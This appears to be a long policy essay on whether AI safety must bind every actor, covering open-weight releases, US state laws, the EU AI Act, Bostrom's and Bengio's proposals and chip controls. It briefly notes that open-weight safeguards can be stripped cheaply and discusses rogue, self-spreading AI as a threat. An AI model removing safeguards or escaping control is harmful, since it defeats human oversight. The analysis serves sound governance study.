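American politicians have treated open weights mainly as a problem of dependence on China. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, released the results of an investigation they had begun in April (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Their examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

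In the full report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairs compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from.

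The report's chairs state that anyone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If that is right, an open-weight model has already helped someone break into well-funded institutions, though the breaches were far from a catastrophe.

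The chairs conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind American ones in areas such as cybersecurity, because GLM-5.3 matched a model Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. That gap is within AISI's estimate of four to seven months, so it is less of a change from the past than the chairs imply.

Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, records of which AI models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These could reduce the risk of hidden flaws and of dependence on a foreign supplier. They would hardly affect N, because criminals could still use GLM-5.3. An American open-weight model of equal ability would give them a second option. A policy can therefore replace Chinese open weights with American ones while making it harder to limit who can use a dangerous capability.

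The third step, estimating how soon somebody else will release the same ability, depends partly on how easily rivals can copy a closed model. The chairs write that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. A company that keeps its weights closed but sells access to the public may therefore still help an open-weight rival catch up. But the chairs also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which could considerably delay an open release.

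### Allowing for a release that nobody can undo

Because a release is permanent, waiting is valuable if the developer will learn something from it. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model is safe to publish, and three more months of testing would settle the question. Publishing now has a 90% chance of giving people the benefits three months early and a 10% chance of causing permanent harm. Waiting is better if the harm would be more than nine times as large as the benefit of publishing three months early. A pandemic would far exceed that threshold, but a minor increase in fraud might not.

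If a rival is certain to release a model with the same ability next month, delaying release prevents only one month of harm, unless defenders can use that month to prepare. Delay is also less useful if the extra tests can't settle whether the model is safe. In that case, the developer should look for better evidence, such as from a staged release to people who will try to break the safeguards.

For gpt-oss, the steps favour release. OpenAI's modified version was mostly no better than o3, and it failed at realistic hacking without hints. Other developers had already published models almost as good at biology. Withholding the weights would therefore have delayed access to dangerous capabilities very little. The study doesn't estimate how much defenders would gain, but the added danger was so small that the benefit didn't need to be large to justify release.

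Even a modest chance that a model could take a novice most of the way to a biological weapon would justify keeping its weights closed if no comparable open-weight model existed. A rival might be months behind, so the benefit of publishing early would be a few months of cheaper access.

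## Deciding whom safety rules must bind

If one developer keeps a dangerous model closed, that does little to stop others from releasing theirs. On the single-actor argument, safety must therefore hold for every actor, and advocates of the argument usually infer that rules must bind every actor too. Current laws mostly cover a handful of very large companies.

### From "one is enough" to "everyone must obey"

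A safety rule can stop a dangerous actor by binding someone else. Airports, for example, are required to screen passengers, which stops hijackers who would ignore any law against hijacking. Bostrom proposes a similar approach for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make all synthetic DNA to order. Nobody else would then need a synthesis machine, and governments would have to supervise only those companies.

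Binding only a few actors works as long as everyone who wants to do harm depends on something those actors control. The developer of a closed model controls access to it, so a rule for the developer also limits millions of users. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls access, and governments must either find another bottleneck or deal with the users directly.

The inference is also weak because a rule that doesn't bind everyone can still be worth having, and its value depends on whom it doesn't bind.

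### What 95% coverage is worth

Suppose 1,000 actors can cause some catastrophe and each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so per year. The yearly risk is about 1%. If a law binds 950 of them and makes them perfectly safe, it cuts the risk twentyfold, to the 0.05% that comes from the other 50.

In a second case, the total risk is the same, but the 50 actors the law does not bind account for 99% of it. Perfect compliance with the law again lowers the yearly risk, but only from 1% to 0.99%.

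When the risk is small, the fraction that remains is

1 − c × e

where c is the share of the total danger that comes from the actors the law binds, and e is the fraction of their danger that the law removes. If the bound actors account for 60% of the danger and the law halves it, 70% of the risk remains. The share of *actors* who are bound doesn't appear in the formula at all.

The second case better describes malice, because someone who plans mass murder will not register with a regulator. But a company that runs millions of AI agents may account for a far larger share of the danger from carelessness than its share of all actors, so a law that binds five companies could cover most of the risk of losing control of an AI.

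Safety rules must bind nearly everyone when many triggers are likely. If we expect 20 triggers a year, a twentyfold cut still leaves an average of one a year, and a 63% chance of at least one in any given year.

### Three American state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

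Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must cover how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights from theft and manage risks from using their own models internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization is about 1.2 billion deaths, so the law covers much smaller disasters than the single-actor argument does.

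SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced an earlier version's computing-power test for large developers with California's revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large ones to file an ownership statement with the state.

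Illinois added independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The other two states don't require audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied. An audit can therefore catch a company that ignores its framework, but a company could pass by following a weak one.

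| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties apply to | Developers over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | The same | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Main start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit | Regulator can demand access to test a model |
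| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

These laws have effects beyond their own states. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate nationwide, including in these states.

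### The EU AI Act and open models

The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It places duties on the provider of any general-purpose model, and heavier ones if the model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure.

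An article in the European Union's *General-purpose AI models* exempts open-source developers from only two duties, which concern technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The exemption applies if the developers publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free licence. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that the developer must not make money from the model.

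None of this applies to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that their providers have the additional obligations even if the model is open-source. The Act therefore fits the single-actor argument better than the American laws do, since a small company that publishes a very powerful model has the same safety duties as a large one that sells access.

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission still says its first choice is technical discussions with companies, and the office may have too few staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a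 report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Even a fully staffed office would have to act before the weights became public, because afterwards it could fine the developer but couldn't recall the copies.

### Who falls outside

**Small developers.** A start-up that raises $2 billion from investors but sells nothing has no revenue, so it escapes most of the American duties however powerful its model is. If it trains with more than 10²⁶ operations, it must still report incidents. But the penalty clauses in all three state laws cover only large frontier developers, so the start-up would not face those fines for failing to report. In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk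 in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CADE reports that in Europe, someone who modifies a model may count as its provider, particularly if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person most likely to make an open-weight model dangerous is well below that threshold.

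**Foreign developers.** The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it can cover a foreign company that sells access there. But a developer with no office, staff or customers in the state could still publish weights that New Yorkers download, and the attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from it. The EU has the same difficulty with a company that doesn't need the European market.

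All four laws rely on developers to identify themselves, file documents and report their own incidents, which a criminal group will not do. Employees who speak up are the best hope of discovering a hidden project inside a legitimate company, so the whistleblower rules matter more than they may look.

The American and EU laws would mostly not cover military AI, even though armed forces could be among the most capable actors. The New York law defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another *nongovernmental* group, and the Illinois bill does the same. All three American laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

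### Whom penalties deter

A fine deters a company if its expected cost is higher than what the company saves by breaking the rule. Suppose skipping some safety tests saves $2 million. Under the state laws, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, so the company comes out ahead even if it is certain to pay, unless bad publicity or further violations add to the cost. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. Even a 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of €3 million, which is more than the tests would have cost.

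Lawsuits after a disaster are a weaker incentive, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a firm worth $10 billion has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected annual harm to the public is $1 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is only $10 million. It therefore has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. The laws above partly avoid this problem because regulators can punish a missing framework or a false statement before anyone gets hurt.

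The threat of punishment does not deter someone who expects or wants to die in the attack. Bostrom argues that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught. The threat of prison may also fail against someone who frees an AI on principle and is willing to become a martyr. Only measures that stop these people beforehand will help.

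### Bostrom's four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

If a technology lets a few people devastate civilization, Bostrom sees four possible responses: restrict technological development, change the range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

He rejects the first in its general form. Stopping all dangerous invention would require stopping nearly all invention everywhere, and he regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He does support slowing particular technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, which he calls differential technological development. For example, researchers could avoid developing cheaper ways to enrich uranium and work on detecting disease outbreaks. This gives people more time to prepare, but it can't fix a vulnerability if no good defence is ever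 found.

Changing people's motives helps less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilization might reduce the risk from an unknown technology of this kind by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know how many attackers it would require. Suppose 8,000 people are willing, and the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere between one and 8,000 on a logarithmic scale. Halving the group then helps only if the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000, which has a probability of about 8%.

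This calculation assumes that thousands of willing people already have the means. If the expected number of triggers is far below one, halving the number of dangerous people roughly halves the risk. Bostrom accepts something close to this for the first few years of a technology that only specialists can use, when screening applicants to certain laboratories could meaningfully reduce the risk.

He puts most weight on the other two. Preventive policing means a state can intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, including people whom punishment doesn't deter. Global governance means states can reliably settle their most serious common problems, even when some have strong reasons to refuse. Protection against a biological weapon that one person could use to kill billions would require both. The attack could begin in a single country that declined to monitor its citizens,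 perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. The single-actor argument therefore applies to states as well as individuals.

### Bengio's treaty, laboratories and social reforms

Bengio wants international control too, but he starts with the AI systems rather than the people who might use them. In his 2023 post, he suggested that a good start would be to ban giving autonomy to powerful systems, "say beyond the abilities of GPT-4", through national laws and a treaty. Rival states would have a reason to sign because a rogue AI could endanger everyone regardless of nationality. Fear of nuclear war similarly brought the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate.

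Companies now sell agents built on models much more capable than that line would allow, so a ban at that level would require them to withdraw products that people use every day. The ban he proposed to the UN Security Council in 2026 depends less on any one model, but somebody would still have to decide which systems it covers.

In the FAQ, Bengio proposes that neutral international organisations, governed by a broad group of stakeholders, develop the most powerful AI. He describes them as a combination of the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear sites, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states run together. The organisations would keep the model weights and some of the engineering methods secret, and build safe AI systems that could help fight rogue ones.

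One objection is that secrecy would slow honest researchers while rogue groups carried on in hiding. Bengio replies that hidden projects would probably have less money and fewer top scientists, and that governments could watch for and punish states that start them, which is why he wants agreements with "real teeth". His reply is fairly convincing for projects that need enormous resources, where controls on AI chips might also help. It is much weaker for a capability that a small team can build from published methods.

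Bengio also suggests that if somebody creates a rogue AI despite the treaties, a safe superhuman AI built by such an organisation might protect people from it. He calls this protection "tricky", and it brings back the problem of trusting one very powerful system and whoever controls it.

His other proposals aim to reduce the number of people who would want to cause mass harm. They include food and health care for everyone, much less inequality, schooling that develops compassion and critical thinking, and worldwide mental health care. He also wants a political system that ends war and makes armies unnecessary.

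Most of these reforms would be good even if AI posed no danger, but they are a slow and uncertain way to reduce that danger. Kaczynski and Ivins, for example, were both highly educated. Better mental health care might have helped in such cases by allowing someone to notice the danger earlier. Bengio would also like economic systems that rely less on competition and profit, which is the only one of these reforms aimed at careless companies.

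### What states and companies have agreed so far

No agreement yet resembles the treaty Bengio proposes. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. They promised to cooperate but accepted no specific limits. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, legally binds countries that ratify it, but it deals mainly with human rights and democracy and leaves out national defence.

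At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), made more specific promises. They said they would publish safety frameworks, state what level of risk they considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own level.

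Z.ai's signature matters because the company now publishes some of the most capable open-weight models. But a company that breaks its commitments risks little more than its reputation, and the commitments don't bind developers that never signed.

### Whether full coverage would be worse than the risk

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output. The cameras would also record whatever people typed, so encryption would not hide it. A system like this could detect someone running a dangerous model at home, which no existing AI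 law can do.

A system for identifying dangerous people would still make mistakes. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, and one in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. A system that caught 99.9% of those 8,000 would miss eight. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would accuse eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. That ratio would require a false alarm rate of 0.01%, and the system would still miss eight plotters, which is too many if one is enough.

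Deliberate abuse is a bigger worry. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority enforce its views on everyone. A harmful ideology that captured a world government might never lose power. In his paper, he explicitly leaves open whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He claims only that the world's vulnerability, if real, is one more reason for stronger policing and governance.

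Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a specific threat before building a surveillance system, because the system takes years to build and the warning could come only days ahead. They could build it early and leave most of it switched off, but he concedes that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could activate. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use and revealing only the information that a decision requires. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built during a crisis. He may be right, but his argument assumes that the safeguards would survive the crisis.

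Bengio cites Bostrom's paper when he rejects a global dictatorship with second-by-second surveillance. He objects to the loss of democracy and human rights, but he also thinks the plan would not achieve its purpose. A government that controlled both a centralised AI and political power would probably focus on keeping that power, as authoritarian governments have done before. In the FAQ he adds that such a government lacks the checks that correct bad decisions. Its leaders might, for example, convince themselves that an AI accident would not harm them.

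Bengio's reply uses the single-actor argument against its most extreme remedy, total surveillance, which reduces the number of people who can cause one catastrophe but creates an actor that can cause another. If a world surveillance regime had a 1% chance per year of turning into a permanent tyranny, the chance over 50 years would be about 39%. If it removed a 0.1% yearly risk of devastation, it would eliminate a risk of about 5% over the same period. Surveillance would then make sense only if the devastation were at least eight times as bad as the tyranny. If the yearly risk of devastation were 10%, the answer would probably be different, so disagreements about surveillance may come from disagreements about N and p.

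Many policies fall between Panopticon-style surveillance of everyone and doing nothing. Bengio points out that democracies already regulate weapons, monitor large flows of money and control nuclear material. These rules miss some people, and few citizens would accept the measures needed to reach everyone.

### When partial coverage is worth having

Safety rules that bind only some actors are most valuable when a few identifiable actors account for most of the danger. This is roughly true of the risk of losing control of frontier AI. The companies with the most capable agents are large, publicly known and sensitive to fines, and their mistakes have already caused incidents. Laws like SB 53 bind most of them but impose only light duties.

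Binding these companies also affects people whom the law doesn't mention. If a rule keeps a dangerous model closed for six more months, N stays low for that long, and defenders can use the time. Bostrom makes a similar case for imperfect measures such as licences and background checks in biology, which protect against some dangerous technologies but not all.

The benefit of a safety law shrinks if dangerous work moves to companies the law doesn't cover. Suppose a rule halves the risk from companies that account for 80% of it, leaving 60% of the original risk. If customers then switch to unregulated developers until the covered share falls to 60%, the remaining risk rises to 70%, even though every covered company obeys. This is a reason to base duties on what a model can do, as the EU partly does, rather than on how much its developer earns.

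A stricter law for frontier developers comes too late for a capability that anyone can download. Governments can still impose rules on the suppliers of other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA. But if one country refuses to do this, its suppliers can serve customers turned away everywhere else, so these rules need wide international agreement much more than rules about company frameworks do.

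## Judging whether control of computing power can cover every actor

Many people who accept the single-actor argument favour compute governance, which means controlling AI chips and data centres to govern who can train or run powerful models. They favour it because even a criminal who ignores every AI law needs computer chips. Governments would only have to supervise a few suppliers, as with synthetic DNA.

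Chips are easier to control than most things an attacker needs. They are physical objects, so people can't copy them over the internet as they can a model's weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a small number of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for chip-printing machines.

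### Training, retraining and running a model

How much a regulator can see depends on how an actor uses the chips. The usual unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The threshold in California's law is 10²⁶ operations. A training run that achieves 40% of the H100's full speed would need about 32,000 of them for three months to reach it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that this year's largest training runs take about three times as many operations as the threshold.

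Nobody can hide a data centre of that size, because its power use and physical footprint would show up in electricity monitoring and satellite images, as Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

Retraining an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, about 320 H100s could do 1% of that computation in three months. A cloud company would notice a customer renting that many chips, but satellite images would not reveal them. Removing safeguards takes far less computation, and teaching a model new skills can take much more.

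Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Barnett estimates that a model requiring 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few.

| Activity | Chips required | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 10,000 to 100,000 | Anyone with satellite images or electricity records |
| Retraining with 1% of the original computation | Hundreds, for months | A cloud company, or an inspector with a register of chips |
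| Removing safeguards | A few thousand dollars' worth of rented time | Hardly anyone |
| Running GLM-5.3 privately | About eight | Hardly anyone |

Control of chips can therefore keep N, the number of capable actors, small only while actors have to train the dangerous model themselves. Once they can download it, chip control still limits how much they can do with it. Running the hundreds of thousands of tireless AI researchers that Bengio fears would require a large, visible data centre, but someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only one copy of the model.

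### How a training threshold decays

Lawmakers count training operations because a developer can calculate the number before training starts, and because more computation usually produces a more capable model, though the relationship is loose. Rahman cites estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If the GPT-5 estimate is right, one of the best models of 2025 fell below California's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which in May 2026 was still the largest open-weight model by training operations, also fell below it.

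A fixed threshold also covers less each year, because better methods and data reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that took C operations takes C/rᵗ after t years. If r is 3, the estimate used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an ability that took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, three years later. This is below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

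The true rate is probably higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of about 10 per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The table shows, for each rate, how many operations would be needed in three years for an ability that needs 10²⁶ today.

| Yearly reduction | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed for a three-month run |
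|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | about 4,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | about 1,200 |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | about 32 |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10²⁰ | less than one |

Ho's best guess is that a project needing one of the world's largest data centres today would fit in a small server room in three years. At the low end of the range, it would still need thousands of chips.

The range is this wide because few companies publish how much computation they use and because researchers measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only a 1.6-fold improvement per year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay the same. That figure leaves out gains from better data, which Ho thinks account for much of the progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the yearly fall in the computation needed to match an existing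 ability.

The spread of a dangerous capability depends on how easily other developers can catch up, which can take much less computation than developing the capability first. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of the larger model's ability for about 3% of the training computation. Gundlach's figure is therefore probably too low when applied to catching up.

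Small actors may also benefit less than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that is right, someone with 32 chips can't assume that the average rate applies to them. But the finding is based on tiny experiments, with results extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

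Regulators could keep lowering the threshold. If it had to fall tenfold each year, a law that starts at 10²⁶ operations and covers a handful of companies would need a threshold of 10²³ within three years. It would then cover university groups and start-ups, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

### More computing power at run time

A model that spends longer on each problem can do better without any extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute threshold is based on training operations and that none places duties on running a model. A model below these thresholds could therefore become dangerous if someone with enough chips lets it work for longer.

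This is more of a problem for rules than for control of chips in general, because the actor has to pay for the extra computation every time. If a dangerous task takes thousands of chips, only an actor with a large data centre can do it. This protection weakens as models need less computation to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines several estimates into an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold per year, though those estimates differ by about a factor of ten. At that rate, a job that needs eight chips today would need one in a little over two years.

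### "The Closing Window"

Barnett asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. MIRI wants such restraint, and its researchers have drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also require registration and monitoring of every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Barnett builds on this plan and lists 15 developments that could defeat it, from chip smuggling to war between the United States and China.

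Barnett judges five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse. Two are advances in how to build AI, and nobody can erase that knowledge. The other three are training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing an AI that can survive and spread without human help.

Barnett's most important claim is that a catastrophically dangerous model, once released, could "very likely" run on an unmonitored cluster. GLM-5.3 supports this, since it needs eight chips, about half of what the draft treaty would allow without registration. Rahman calls that treaty the most restrictive proposal in the literature. If a much larger future model needed 80 chips, the treaty would at first cover anyone who ran it, but at Tadepalli's rate the model would fit on 16 in less than two years.

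Deleting the model would not help much. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Even a company that kept its model secret and then deleted it could not prove to a rival country that no copy remained, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Barnett concludes that governments have to prevent the training of such models, because containing them afterwards may be prohibitively difficult.

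This conclusion is convincing if a single copy of a model is dangerous. It is harder to apply because Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to become so, or use it to help build a dangerous successor. Nobody can yet test for this reliably before training. Barnett accepts that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting early for that reason. But that uncertainty could justify acting at almost any time, so it doesn't show that the chance to act is ending now.

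### What a halt would require

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish between capacities that governments would need: restricting training, restricting the running of models, and restricting post-training, which includes retraining. If a dangerous model already exists, restrictions on training come too late and governments need the other two.

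The paper lists 35 measures and rates how ready each is. Governments could already track chip shipments, inspect data centres, protect whistleblowers and verify that a chip factory has shut down. The least ready have no working prototypes. They include monitoring consumer computers, making models that run only on approved hardware, and making models that nobody can retrain. These are the measures that would matter most for a model that people have already downloaded.

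One of the paper's plans is a worldwide pause in AI chip production. Rival states could easily verify it, because they would only have to confirm that a few dozen factories were not making new advanced chips. Barnett and colleagues suggest this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without control over existing chips.

That seems optimistic. By the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equivalent to roughly 22 million H100s. Using all of them for a year would allow a training run several hundred times larger than any in 2026. Nobody could gather them all, but even a small fraction would be enough for much larger runs than today's, and better methods would let the same chips do more each year. Tadepalli also simulated AI research with a fixed stock of chips, and AI accelerated its own development in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the model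 leaves out the need for chips for training and experiments, which could slow progress.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives some evidence of how well chip controls work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

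Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It also estimated the number of sellers on China's grey market and how much each sold, which gave a median of 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the first estimate depends heavily on a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

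Customs records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and Epoch AI's total may already include some of these servers.

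On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Nvidia has a strong commercial interest in denying that smuggling happens, so his admission is good evidence that it does, though not of its scale.

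The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, shows how hard it is to count chips after a sale. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips and that Nvidia's audit in late 2025 failed to find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. A year after the audit, US officials and Nvidia still had not settled the matter in public.

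Chinese companies can rent chips remotely instead of smuggling them. Megaspeed rented its servers to Alibaba and others, which is generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company has its headquarters in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, objects to this kind of access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know what customers do with rented chips unless it requires cloud companies to identify those customers.

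Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones, because they stay in a known place and the owner can cut the customer off. A country that bans renting may lose this control if customers buy smuggled chips instead.

For the single-actor argument, the number of smuggled chips matters more than their share of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that share at only about 3%, but 660,000 H100s could do about 20 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time, and GLM-5.3 needs only eight chips. The alleged smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists range from six chips that a college student brought in to about 80,000 in one American prosecution. Export controls may slow a country that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but they don't stop someone who needs only six.

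### Tracking chips after the sale

The written *Statement of Jensen Huang* to the committee says that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia has developed Fleet Intelligence, a system to help detect it. Barnett wants governments to go further and require the next generation of chips to work only if they can securely prove where they are. A smuggler could turn off an optional system.

This would not cover chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold per year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, three times what Epoch AI estimates was smuggled to China through 2025.

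Distributed training spreads one run across many sites, which weakens rules based on cluster size. But Rahman finds that chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections together restore much of the lost visibility.

### The power of whoever controls the chips

Monitoring chips is much less intrusive than monitoring people, which is a good reason to prefer it to anything like Bostrom's Panopticon. But it would still concentrate a great deal of power in the way that supporters of open weights fear. Barnett advises governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power over the internet instead. A few cloud companies could then see who uses AI and cut off anyone they chose, or anyone a government told them to.

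Chips that stop working without proof of their location create a similar problem between countries, because whoever checks the proof could disable another country's data centres. A government that fears this has a strong reason to build its own chip factories, and if enough governments did so, production would no longer be concentrated in a few places.

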